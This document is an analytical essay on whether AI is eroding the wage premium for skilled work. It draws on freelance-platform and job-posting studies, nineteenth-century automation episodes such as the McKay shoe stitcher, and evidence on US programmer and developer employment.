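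The average wage gain that Althoff and Reichardt estimate depends heavily on the cost of adopting AI. Using survey data, they put this cost at about a quarter of a worker's output, and somewhat more for workers who find AI harder to learn. When they include it, the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile wage still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%. With so small an average gain and so much narrowing, some better-paid workers probably earn less in real terms than they would without AI. Althoff and Reichardt consider the estimate conservative because they expect adoption to get cheaper.

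SIEPR reports a lifetime gain of 15 to 45% for lower-skilled workers, but in the paper that range applies to current workers in general, before adoption costs. There is no unemployment in the model, so every worker whose tasks AI takes over finds another job.

### Evidence from job postings and freelance contracts

The models mostly describe what AI could do once people have adjusted to it. There is less evidence on whether barriers are already falling, and the broadest study, by Klein Teeselink and Carey, only partly supports the idea that they are. King's College London reports that the study found a fall in wages where AI could do a job's specialised tasks, but Hosseini and Lichtinger's description of it says only that advertised wages did not rise, which is much weaker evidence that skills have become less scarce.

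Klein Teeselink and Carey also found that job postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many exposed tasks, and by more in countries with strict employment protection. Weak demand for workers could hold down advertised pay even if nobody new had become qualified. To tell whether new people are entering an occupation, researchers need to see who is competing for the work, which freelance websites record better than job advertisements do.

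Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026 on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short jobs. They trained a model that used the information clients can see (freelancers' self-descriptions, education and past jobs, ratings, and hourly rates) to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get. They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction, and compared how those contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in job categories with high and low AI exposure.

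Information about skill and experience became less useful for predicting who got work. In the categories most exposed to AI, its importance fell by about 7.8% relative to categories with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. Both changes grew over time. Clients might still have cared about skill and begun to treat a high price as a sign of quality, but demand moved toward cheaper freelancers, which counts against that explanation.

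The usability consultant Nielsen reports further results from the same study in *AI Turns Competence into a Commodity*. Freelancers with strong profiles had always won more contracts than those with weak ones. In the most exposed categories, this advantage shrank by 6.2% over the whole period after ChatGPT's release and by 10.3% in the last four quarters. Most of the advantage therefore remained more than three years after the release.

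Siddiq and Zhang count contracts, not earnings, so they can't tell how far pay fell. They also know each freelancer's hourly rate only as of March 2026. Someone who cut their rate in 2024 to win more work would appear to have always charged the lower rate, although Siddiq and Zhang find that rates differ far more between freelancers than they change over time.

A more basic limit for this question is that the sample includes only people who had a contract in 2022, so it leaves out anyone who became a freelancer because of ChatGPT. The study can show clients becoming more willing to substitute one established freelancer for another, but not whether lower barriers let newcomers in.

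Manav Raj, Shun Yiu and Robert Seamans looked more directly at entry. According to Knowledge at Wharton, their data include about 6.6 million records of how 312,143 freelancers applied for jobs on a large platform. After ChatGPT's release, new freelancers joined in large numbers, and established ones changed how they worked to stay competitive. The entry argument predicts this, at least in a market that anyone with a computer can join.

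The largest estimate of lost pay comes from China. In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 5 million job postings from 2018 to 2024 and calculated each neighbourhood's AI exposure from the jobs advertised there in 2018. After ChatGPT's release, posted wages in a neighbourhood with exposure one standard deviation higher fell by about 13 to 14% relative to others. They call this a "high-skill trap" because employers in the exposed areas were still advertising more highly skilled jobs.

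There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused a fall of this size. Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, well before ChatGPT, when the government was tightening regulation of technology companies. To account for the regulation, the authors control for each neighbourhood's share of technology jobs, and they find no difference in wage trends between 2020 and 2022. But the estimated effect is largest in 2023, when OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China and local alternatives were only beginning to spread. By 2024 the estimate is smaller and no longer statistically significant.

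The paper's explanation is also less well supported than its main result. The authors suggest that AI made skilled tasks easier and that too many workers crowded into the same fields. They tested both mechanisms with the same before-and-after method, and the estimates have the expected sign, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.44). The Beijing figures fit the pessimists' account, but they would also fit a slump in the city's technology sector that the controls only partly captured.

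### Licences and liability

Upwork clients can hire almost anyone, so the site is a poor guide to medicine or law. AI may enable a person to do a lawyer's work, but they would still need a licence to practise. If the law keeps newcomers out, PSS is effectively zero and only the productivity term in Hosseini and Lichtinger's formula remains. Licensed workers would then earn more as AI improved if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, their pay could fall even without new competitors.

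Hosseini and Lichtinger account for licensing, but probably not enough. The version of their model with retraining times gives each occupation its own entry cost, meant partly to reflect that few outsiders join licensed professions. But the model multiplies this cost by the retraining time, so when AI makes legal work quicker to learn, the cost of entering law falls in proportion, as if law school and the bar exam had become shorter too. The predicted doubling in the number of lawyers is therefore likely too high unless states also change their rules.

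In a licensed profession such as radiology, it is hard to tell whether AI has held back pay. According to Althoff and Reichardt, about two thirds of US radiology departments use AI. Between 2016 and 2024, the number of radiologists grew by 23% and their pay by 30%, compared with 10% and 37% for the average occupation. This is the pattern we would expect if AI had simplified the job, and Althoff and Reichardt count it as support for their model. But radiologists must still be licensed doctors, so AI can't have let people into the job without medical school. AI may have made the job easier for doctors, or the slower pay growth may have nothing to do with AI.

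Liability can protect skilled workers even in jobs that don't require a licence. If a novice uses AI to design a beam and it fails, the client needs someone who can pay for the damage, and an insurer may refuse to cover a person who couldn't have spotted the error. Employers would therefore keep paying qualified people to check and sign the work, but they might need far fewer of them if checking takes much less time than doing the work.

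In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) hopes that AI will open expert work to more people. He argues that computers made economic hierarchies steeper, because information is mainly an input to decisions, and elite experts make the decisions. People had expected computers to flatten those hierarchies by making information available to everyone. AI can support the decision itself, so it could let more workers take on some of the high-stakes tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers, programmers and teachers.

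Lowering these barriers would reduce the scarcity that makes elite experts expensive, a danger Autor later warned about when he discussed abundant skills. His 2024 essay is more hopeful, partly because it is about newcomers who already have "complementary knowledge". A nurse practitioner who uses AI to help with a diagnosis already knows how to examine a patient and when an answer looks wrong. If AI made that knowledge unnecessary too, the nurse practitioner would have no advantage over anyone else in doing the work.

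## Did earlier automation move workers into better-paid work?

Average wages rose over two centuries of automation, but an average can rise because some people get better jobs, even if workers displaced by machines never recover. History fully supports the optimists only if better-paid work appeared and displaced workers got some of it.

### Artisans and factories

Nineteenth-century factories often replaced skilled people with less skilled ones. In the usual account of American manufacturing, semi-skilled machine operators, unskilled labourers and a few mechanics replaced craft workers. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, tested this account with an 1899 government study of hand and machine production. They could attribute only 7 to 15% of the fall in the skill that production required to powered machinery. Much of the rest may have come from factories splitting crafts into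 steps simple enough for people without the full training.

Shoemaking provides the clearest evidence of what happened to the artisans themselves. In 1860 the United States had more than 130,000 shoemakers, about 2% of all workers. The following year, manufacturers began using the McKay stitcher, a machine that sewed soles onto shoes. A less skilled worker with the machine could sew soles 60 times as fast as an artisan without it.

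In *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, Cockriel (2024) used the machine's uneven spread to measure its effects. Gordon McKay, who owned the patent, leased the machine in a limited number of places, and only 15 counties had it in 1870. Factories in those counties sold shoes across the country by rail, so shoemakers elsewhere faced more competition where shipping was cheap. Cockriel followed individual shoemakers from one census to the next and compared them with other craftsmen in the same places, to see whether the gap between the two groups was larger in counties more exposed to this competition.

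Between 1860 and 1870, almost 70% of shoemakers in the most exposed counties left the trade, compared with about 54% in the least exposed. In the counties that had the machine, about 19% of shoemakers had moved by 1870 into shoe factories, which paid less than traditional shoemaking. Exposed shoemakers were also more likely to become labourers or farmers. By 1880, shoemakers from the most exposed counties worked in occupations that paid about 2.5 to 4.5% less than those of shoemakers from the least exposed counties. Among those who reported property in 1870, shoemakers from the most exposed counties had about 15% less, a loss equal to 1.3 years of wages.

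These pay estimates use the typical wage of each person's occupation, because the censuses of the time didn't record earnings. They therefore miss any pay cut among people who stayed in the trade. Cockriel estimated the total loss from people's choices of occupation. Changing occupation is hard, so if far more people than usual leave a trade, its expected future earnings have probably fallen a lot. By this method, the most exposed shoemakers lost the equivalent of 2.2 years of wages, and their children lost 2.5 years.

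The children lost out because many would have followed their fathers into the trade. Before the machine, 29% of shoemakers' children were shoemakers ten years later. Afterwards far fewer were, and they didn't move into other skilled trades. Those from the most exposed counties ended up in occupations that paid up to 7.6% less, and fewer stayed in full-time education or became managers. The machine created some skilled jobs, but in 1870 the shoe industry and McKay's company together employed fewer than 100 machinists, while shoe manufacturing had lost more than 35,000 jobs.

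Other people gained, including young workers from poorer families. Before the machine, young people entering the industry came from families with about 40% more property than other young workers' families. By 1870, new entrants' families had 33% less. As in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, a lower entry barrier let poorer people in and reduced the value of the old skill. Buyers also gained because factory prices in Massachusetts fell by 37%.

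The artisans' losses do not show up in the industry's average wage, which rose as shoemaking mechanised. Between 1860 and 1870, annual pay per worker in shoe manufacturing rose by 22% before adjusting for inflation, while in other manufacturing it fell by 4%. Some of the rise may reflect small shops closing and dropping out of the figures.

In England, the same kind of change was much easier on artisans. The economic historian Hillary Vipond traced the bootmaking trade through more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared, but few existing bootmakers lost their jobs. The old trade shrank because young men stopped entering it. The newsletter Platypus Economics adds that nearly half of the new jobs were in two counties,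 and that Vipond thinks the slow pace of change protected older workers. British censuses didn't record pay, so these figures don't show whether the new jobs were better paid than the old ones.

Elsewhere the effects varied widely. Hand spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain before factories replaced it, and the factory districts offered too few jobs to make up for the lost work, according to *A historical episode of job destroying technology* in Past & Present. Humphries and Schneider estimate that factory spinners in the 1790s probably earned about twice what hand spinners had, but that didn't help people who couldn't get a factory job. Haustein (2025), in *Melting Opportunities*, found a lasting fall of about 12% in ice sellers' earnings when electric refrigerators spread. The home sewing machine, by contrast, created craft work by raising demand for dressmakers, and it brought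 more women into the trade, according to Arenas-Arroyo (2025) in *'The Queen of Inventions'*.

### Computers and middle-paid jobs

Whether new technology replaces skill may depend on which workers are plentiful. Acemoglu, quoted in Lumen Learning's *Technology and the Wage Gap*, argues that migration to English cities in the nineteenth century made unskilled workers abundant, so machines that let them replace artisans were profitable. In the twentieth century, he argues, a growing supply of educated workers made it profitable to develop technology that required their skills.

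From about 1980, computers took over routine tasks, many of them in middle-paid clerical and factory jobs, while employment grew in high-paid professional jobs and low-paid service jobs. Economists call this pattern job polarisation. Autor's 2024 lecture slides, *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise*, present evidence of it from the United States, Europe and other rich countries. Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found that in sixteen European countries between 1993 and 2010, the share of employment in middle-paid occupations fell by 9.3 percentage points, while the share in high-paid occupations rose by 5.6 points and the share in low-paid ones by 3.7.

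More of the growth was therefore in high-paid jobs than in low-paid ones, as the optimists would expect. But a professional job may go to a new graduate while the former clerk moves into cleaning or care work. *New Technologies and the College Premium* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2025) reports that US college graduates earned about 1.5 times as much as other workers in 1965 and about twice as much by 2010. Autor's slides show that real wages fell after 1980 among workers without a degree, even though their numbers shrank relative to graduates, which by itself should have raised their relative pay.

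In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) used more than 18 million résumés from 2000 to 2017 to calculate the "career value" of each occupation in the United States. This is the lifetime earnings that someone in the occupation can expect, counting the chance of a later move into a better or worse one. Between 2000 and 2016, higher wages added about $16,100 to the average career value, but a smaller chance of moving up took away $12,500. In 2004, production workers often moved into management or engineering. By 2016 fewer did, and more left for jobs that paid about the same or less. Some graduates also moved down the job ladder after 2000.

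Industrial robots seem to explain part of this decline. One additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered local career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. About two thirds of that came from lower wages, and the rest from worse chances of being promoted or moving to a better occupation. Those chances fell most for workers with 6 to 20 years of experience, perhaps because they had already invested in one career and had less time to start another. A degree gave workers little protection from these effects.

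Petrova and colleagues predicted American robot adoption from European adoption to separate the effect of robots from that of local economic conditions. Their estimate could be too large if something else, such as foreign competition, hurt the same industries on both continents.

### New work and its fading premium

Wages could rise over two centuries despite both episodes only because new tasks appeared alongside those that machines left behind. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) measured how many people do this new work and what it pays.

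The US Census Bureau keeps a list of job titles and adds new ones as people begin to report them. It added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000, for example. Researchers matched this list to the job descriptions people wrote on census forms in 1940 and 1950 and in surveys between 2011 and 2023. In the recent surveys, 18.3% of workers had jobs with titles introduced since 1970.

People in new kinds of work earned about 17% more per year than people in older kinds (a gap of 0.156 in log earnings). Most of this gap arose because new job titles are more common in well-paid occupations. Among similar people in the same detailed occupation, industry and county, the gap was about 1.8%. It was about 3.8% for new work linked to technology, such as database administration, and 1.0% for other new work, such as conference planning. Longer working hours could explain some of these differences,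 since the data are for annual earnings.

The premium was much larger in the newest jobs. The table shows log earnings in 2011–2023 relative to those in jobs that existed in 1970, with the same controls.

| When the title was introduced | All new work | Linked to technology | Other new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +0.047 | +0.091 | +0.030 |
| 1980–2000 | +0.016 | +0.039 | +0.009 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.008 | about 0 | −0.013 |

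The paper's explanation is that new work needs expertise that few people have at first, and the premium fades as more people learn it. But the table compares jobs of different ages at one time, so the newest jobs might simply be better ones. According to the paper, fading is more likely, because the premium is smaller for older job titles in both kinds of new work. The evidence doesn't show whether the premium fades because more people acquire the skills or because employers want those skills less.

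The study gives less support to the idea that displaced workers get these jobs. New work goes disproportionately to people under 30 and to the well educated, even within the same occupation. Among workers in older kinds of work in 1940, 7.2% had moved into new work by 1950, compared with 19% of those already in new work in 1940. New work for less educated people has also shifted toward health and personal services, which typically pay less. Factory and clerical jobs made up more than 40% of the new work done by people with less than four years of college around 1950, but now make up under 25%.

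One exception comes from the Second World War, when the US government paid for large factories in places that hadn't been major manufacturing centres. In 1950, the share of employment in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in these counties than in similar counties without the factories, although there had been no difference in 1940. People who had lived there before the war were also about 0.4 points more likely to be in new work in 1950. The effect is small beside the national average of 7.2%, but it suggests that existing workers can move into new work when it appears nearby.

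Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, found a similar pattern when they followed technologies instead of job titles. They identified 6,259 technologies from the text of patents and Wikipedia, then searched for them in 300 million job postings. The share of jobs involving a technology that need a degree falls from 57% when the technology first emerges to 34% after 80 years, according to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026). In the 2025 version, the researchers inferred degree requirements from the education of people in each occupation, because few postings stated them.

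Their model assumes that college-educated workers learn new technologies faster, an advantage that disappears as the technology becomes standard and other people learn it. In the simplest version, the skill premium is

ln(wH/wL) = (1/s) · ln(aH/aL) − (1/s) · ln(H/L)

This closely resembles the supply and demand formula for the premium, with wages, labour supplies and s defined as before, but aH and aL are now the weights on skilled and unskilled labour, averaged over all the technologies in use. When more of those technologies are new, aH rises and aL falls. If aH rises from 0.45 to 0.50 and aL falls from 0.55 to 0.50, with s at 1.6, the log premium rises by about 0.125. Skilled workers' pay therefore rises by about 13% relative to unskilled workers' pay.

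A faster flow of new technologies raises the premium only temporarily. If the faster pace continues, there are eventually more old technologies too, and the mix of old and new returns to what it was. Before 1970, 25 to 30 new technologies emerged each year. The number peaked near 250 in the late 1980s and fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s. With these numbers, the model produces a 32% rise in the college premium between 1980 and 2010, which begins to reverse in the 2010s.

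The pace of new technology explains only part of the higher premium. In the 2025 version of their paper, Hassan and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the increase in demand for college-educated workers since 1980 to that pace, and the rest to other changes in production. In that version, they also predict that the premium will have fallen halfway back to its long-run level by 2080 if the pace of new technology doesn't change again.

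Both studies imply that skills were already becoming less scarce long before modern AI, and that new skills kept replacing them. As a new technology, AI should raise the premium in this model by increasing demand for people who learn quickly, but it might also make the premium fade faster by teaching everyone else to use new tools sooner.

### What has to be true for history to repeat itself

Autor's slides give a precise version of the argument from history. The model arranges tasks in order, with machines doing the lower ones and people the higher ones. I is the highest task that machines do, and N is the top of the range, which moves up as new tasks appear. The oldest tasks drop out at the bottom, so the range always has a length of one. People do a share N − I of all tasks, and the wage is

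W = (N − I) · Y/L

where Y/L is output per worker. Automation raises I and cuts the workers' share, while new tasks raise N and restore it. In the earlier example, where automation cut the workers' share from 60% to 54%, output per worker had to rise by about 11% to keep pay steady. If new tasks brought the share back up to 58%, a rise of about 3% would be enough.

The share of income that goes to workers stays constant only if new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones. This has not always happened. Autor and colleagues note that in the United States that share has fallen by about six percentage points since the early 2000s. They think task models explain a fall this large better than older models do, though it may have other causes too.

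For the optimists' argument to work again, three things have to be true:

1. New tasks appear.
2. People do those tasks better than machines, for what each costs.
3. Displaced workers can reach the new tasks.

AI is unlikely to stop new tasks from appearing, and may well create more of them, but it is much less certain that people will do them. In the past, only people could do a new task until programmers had worked out its rules, but modern AI might do it almost as soon as it exists. N would then rise without any increase in the share of tasks that people do. Autor and colleagues discuss the extreme case, "asymptotic task encroachment", in which machines take over more and more tasks until workers' share of income approaches zero. More than four in ten of today's workers in new job titles are in professional and managerial occupations, where many tasks are the kind of office work that AI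 does well.

Our inability to name future occupations is little evidence that none will appear, because nobody could have named most of today's new ones in advance. But this doesn't show that people will do the new tasks better than AI. A stronger reason to expect work for people is that much new work comes from changes in what customers want. About two thirds of the people in new work today have job titles that aren't linked to technology, and some of them, such as drama therapists, do work in which the customer may want a person. Such work could keep many people employed, but the new jobs not linked to technology pay only about 1% more than similar older work, so they are weaker evidence that new work will preserve the skill premium.

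Even if people keep an advantage in new tasks, displaced workers may not move into them. Most American shoemakers didn't, and new work today goes mainly to the young and the well educated. England's bootmakers did better largely because the old trade could shrink as people retired. If AI changes an occupation within a few years, too few workers will retire in that time to offset much of the job loss, and many mid-career workers will have to change occupations.

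The optimists can answer that AI also makes new work quicker to learn, as Hosseini and Lichtinger project. That would help displaced workers, but it would help everyone else too, and new work pays a premium only while few people can do it. If a former accountant could learn a new job in six months, thousands of other people might do the same, and the premium would shrink.

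## What has happened to programmers' jobs and pay?

If AI is already lowering the value of skilled work, the effect should appear first in programming. Programmers use AI more than almost any other group, and it can now do much of what they trained for. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (October 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that Claude writes 90% of its own code. Crane and Soto find that more than 98% of coding jobs are in the fifth of US employment most exposed to AI, compared with 17 to 18% of other jobs, whether they measure exposure by ratings or by records of use.

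AI can write 90% of a developer's code without doing 90% of the job. Suppose a developer spends 40% of the working day writing code, and AI takes over nine tenths of that. The old workload would then take 64% of the day, so the developer could produce about 56% more, as long as checking the AI's code takes no extra time. The Boston University economist Bessen (2026) cites case studies with similar gains, of 30%, 50% or more, in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*.

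### Programmers and developers

Official US statistics split what most people call programming into two occupations. *Computer Programmers*, part of a Bureau of Labor Statistics careers guide, describes programmers as people who turn other people's designs into working code. The Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* says that software developers work out what users need and design the software, and that only some of them also write the code. In practice the two jobs overlap, and Crane and Soto concluded from developers' survey descriptions of their duties that most developers write a lot of code.

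The table combines employer survey data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) with official projections republished on the WageDex website in *Software Developer Job Outlook*.

| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, May 2025 | 92,230 | 1,687,890 |
| Median hourly pay | $48.26 | $65.38 |
| Median annual pay | $100,390 | $135,980 |
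| Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 | −7.3% | +10.2% |

Programmers are now only about 5% of the two groups combined. According to WageDex's *Computer Programmers Salary*, employers had 199,540 of them in May 2019, 132,740 in May 2022 and 92,230 in May 2025. The number therefore fell by about a third in the three years before ChatGPT and by slightly less in the three years after. (Each figure pools three years of surveys, so a sudden change would show up only gradually.)

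In the government's household survey, FRED's *Employed full time* shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 492,000 by 2003, so one of the steepest declines came two decades before ChatGPT. Their number barely changed between 2019 and 2022, then fell by 17% to 352,000 in 2025. This survey and the employer survey differ on how many programmers there are and whether the decline sped up after ChatGPT. One reason may be that workers describe their own jobs in the household survey, while employers choose the job title in the other.

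The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects automation to keep reducing the number of programmers, and some of their more skilled tasks to move to developers. Someone no longer counted as a programmer may therefore still be writing software under another title, so the falling number of programmers is poor evidence that AI has destroyed programming work.

The projected growth for developers is also weak evidence, in the other direction. The new figure is about 10%, well down from the 16% projected for 2024 to 2034 in the previous edition, which O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* reproduces. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the method assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, and staff adjust for AI only where the evidence is convincing. If AI progresses much faster than earlier technology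 did, these projections will miss most of its effect.

### How many coding jobs would there have been without AI?

Crane and Soto avoid the problem of job titles by grouping occupations according to how much coding they involve. O*NET rates the importance of programming skill in each occupation from 1 to 5, and they count an occupation as coding if it scores at least 2.76. Ten occupations qualify, including programmers, database administrators and physicists, and together they make up about 3.7% of US jobs. O*NET has no rating for software developers, and an estimate based on their official task list was low, so Crane and Soto used their own judgement to include them.

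Employment in this group grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. But many coders work for technology companies, which had other troubles in 2022, so Crane and Soto calculated how fast coding jobs would have grown if they had kept pace with the other jobs in each industry.

Suppose 60% of coders work in software firms and 40% in banks. If employment in other jobs grows by 5% in software firms and 1% in banks, coding jobs should grow by 3.4%. If they actually grow by 1%, the 2.4-point shortfall must come from something that affects coders more than their colleagues.

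With this control, annual growth in coding jobs has been about 3.2 percentage points lower since ChatGPT. The slowdown is about as large in industries with few coders, and in the main version of the test there was no clear change among the jobs least exposed to AI. Over three years, the slowdown adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs, because many of the people who would have held them will have found other work, and some may be using their coding skills in jobs such as management.

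The estimate has some weaknesses. Before ChatGPT, coding jobs were already growing about one percentage point a year more slowly than the industry calculation predicted, so part of the shortfall predates the technology. When Crane and Soto made their group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

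The timing is also unclear. On a graph, the gap between actual and predicted jobs widens significantly only in mid-2024, which would be consistent with employers waiting to see how good the models became. But a formal test for sudden changes finds a break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test isn't separating the effects of the pandemic's end from those of AI's arrival, but their sample is too noisy to confirm this.

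Even if AI has reduced the number of programming jobs, that wouldn't prove it had already replaced much coding work. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that expects AI to reduce its need for coders next year may stop recruiting now, before AI has saved it any labour.

### When does cheaper software create jobs?

Bessen emphasises that the number of jobs has still grown. The United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. That total is far above the employer survey's 1.69 million, but it is consistent with the household data that Crane and Soto use. In those data, developers made up about 1.4% of US workers in 2022, or nearly 2.2 million people.

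The two studies can both be right. Bessen asks whether there are more developers than before, while Crane and Soto ask whether there are fewer coders than there would have been otherwise.

Bessen also estimates productivity by dividing the inflation-adjusted output of US software by the number of developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Each piece of software therefore needed less labour. But total output grew by about 9.3% a year, so companies still needed more developers.

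Whether this continues depends largely on the elasticity of demand. Let A be output per worker, Q the quantity of software sold and L the number of workers, so that

L = Q/A

Suppose the price falls in step with productivity, so that doubling A halves the price. If e is the elasticity of demand, Q then rises in proportion to A^e. Dividing by A gives

L = constant · A^(e − 1)

For a small productivity gain of g percent, employment changes by about (e − 1) · g percent, so it grows if e is above 1 and shrinks if e is below 1. The table shows the effect of a 50% productivity gain, which cuts the price by a third.

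| Elasticity of demand | Extra software sold | Change in jobs, by the rule of thumb | Change in jobs, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +84% | +25% | +22% |
| 0.5 | +22% | −25% | −18% |

The same AI tool could therefore create or eliminate about a fifth of the jobs, depending entirely on the customers.

The rule holds only if customers get the whole gain as lower prices, but software companies may keep some of it as profit or spend it on AI subscriptions. If prices fall only half as fast as productivity rises, in percentage terms, jobs grow only if e is above 2. With e at 1.5, the 50% productivity gain would then cut jobs by about 10%.

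Bessen infers from the growth in output that demand for software is elastic. If people bought more software only because prices fell, e would be about 1.5 (9.3 divided by 6.0). But demand can also grow for other reasons, such as more businesses moving their work online. If sales would have grown by 5% a year at constant prices, falling prices explain only the other 4.3 points, and e is about 0.7. In that case, further productivity gains would reduce the number of developers needed, even though jobs had been growing. Bessen has good evidence that demand grew faster than productivity, but much less evidence that productivity caused that growth. He also counts better quality and new products as part of the response to technology, which makes it harder to separate the effect of productivity from other causes of growth in demand.

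The slowdown that Crane and Soto find doesn't fit the rule neatly either. Productivity growth rose by 2.1 points a year after 2022. Even if customers bought no extra software when prices fell, that would take only about 2.1 points a year off job growth, less than the 3.2 that Crane and Soto estimate. With e at 1.5, it would add about one point. The two studies count different groups of workers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that measured productivity gains can't be the whole explanation. Companies may have cut recruitment in anticipation of AI, or demand for coders may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI.

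Demand can also stop being elastic. Bessen's example is textiles, where machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a piece of cloth during the nineteenth century. Cloth became so much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it, that the industry employed more workers for over a century. By the mid-twentieth century, people had full closets and manufacturers already used textiles in a wide range of other products. Lower prices then added few sales, so further automation reduced employment. In terms of the rule, e had fallen from above 1 to below 1.

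An early sign of the same change in software would be output growing more slowly than output per developer. That hadn't happened by 2025. Bessen thinks demand for new products will keep creating jobs in the near future, and points out that the number of developers grew between 2003 and 2025 even though their productivity rose by 150%. He sees the decades-long decline of the "computer programmer" role as an example of roles changing while the work continues.

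But the rule also assumes that every extra piece of software needs some human labour. Bessen accepts that jobs could fall if AI produced software without human labour. For now, he argues, companies need people to design products and check that the software does what it should. If AI took over those tasks too, software sales could keep growing without adding jobs.

### Fewer openings for juniors

The total number of jobs also doesn't show the shift in demand away from junior developers. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) analysed nearly all online job vacancies in the United States. After ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior developers fell by 14 to 15% relative to vacancies for senior developers. The fall was smaller in related technical occupations and absent in mechanical engineering, so a general reluctance to hire beginners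 is unlikely to explain it.

Employers also began asking for more experience, mostly within the same job titles. In the junior jobs they still advertised, they put more emphasis on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on AI skills.

Employers' demand for more experience is a problem for the argument that AI makes skill unnecessary. If anyone could now do a developer's job with AI, employers should be asking for less experience. AI may instead be taking over the basic coding that juniors used to do, which leaves work that needs more judgement. Programming would then be changing as accounting did, with fewer jobs and a higher entry barrier. However, employers can also ask for more experience simply because more experienced people are looking for work, and the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 put many developers on the job market.

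US job postings for software developers have since partly recovered. According to the job site Indeed's Hiring Lab, they rose by almost 15% between February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code, and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7%. Developer postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, whereas postings for all jobs were about where they had been in February 2020.

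Developer job postings rose between May 2025 and May 2026, which we would not expect if better AI simply replaced developers. Other occupations with high AI exposure also recovered more than average over the past year. But senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in developer postings, so beginners have benefited little. Roles with AI in the title accounted for 37%, including some of the same senior roles.

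The newest figures are weaker. In *State of the tech job market*, the newsletter writer Rachitsky (2026) reports that open engineering roles at technology companies grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% over the past year. There were fewer open roles in November 2026 than in March. Hiring has been falling for longer. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from a peak of 239,000 in 2022.

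The number of developers can reach a record high even while hiring halves. Most openings in any occupation exist because someone has left, and fewer people leave when jobs are hard to find. Total employment can therefore keep growing while people trying to enter the field or change employer find very few openings.

Since January 2024, engineering openings in Rachitsky's data have risen by 44% while hires have fallen by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to recruit. But the openings are worldwide and the hires are only in the United States, so some of the gap could come from companies recruiting more engineers abroad.

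There is also slight evidence of the move into "higher-value" work that the optimists expect. Product managers, who decide what software a company should build, made up 21% of hires across the five main product roles over the past year, up from 16% in 2021. Their openings have also grown faster than engineers' openings since the start of 2023. But the number of product managers hired has been roughly flat. Their share rose because total hiring across the five roles fell, so there are few new product manager jobs for displaced engineers to move into.

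### Over-hiring, interest rates and outsourcing

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online. Crane and Soto found that employment in the industries with the most coders grew by 4.7% a year between February 2020 and October 2022, and has since shrunk by about 1% a year. By mid-2025 it was almost exactly what it would have been if it had kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate. A return to the earlier trend can therefore explain the slump in these industries without AI.

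Over-hiring does not explain the slowdown among coders as easily. If a company lays off coders and everyone else in equal proportion, the industry control removes the effect. Over-hiring could produce the 3-point gap only if companies had hired disproportionately many coders. Crane and Soto's data show little sign of that, since the number of coders had only just returned to its pre-pandemic trend by late 2022.

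Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to fund projects that would pay off years later. The control also removes the effect of higher rates on whole industries, but it may miss differences between jobs within a company. New software often takes years to pay off, so a company short of money might cut developers before sales staff. A tax change in the same year had a similar effect, because companies had to spread the deduction for research spending, including many developers' salaries, over several years. The tax change is probably not the main cause of the slowdown, which also appears in industries with few coders, where the change should matter less.

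Outsourcing is the hardest rival explanation to rule out with these data. The careers publisher Vault lists it among the reasons for the decline in programmers' jobs, along with AI and computer users who can now write their own programs. If a US bank moves its coding to another country and keeps its other staff, the share of coders in its US workforce falls, just as it would if AI had replaced them. Even with the industry control, both would appear as a shock to coders. Telling them apart would require data on what the same companies were doing abroad.

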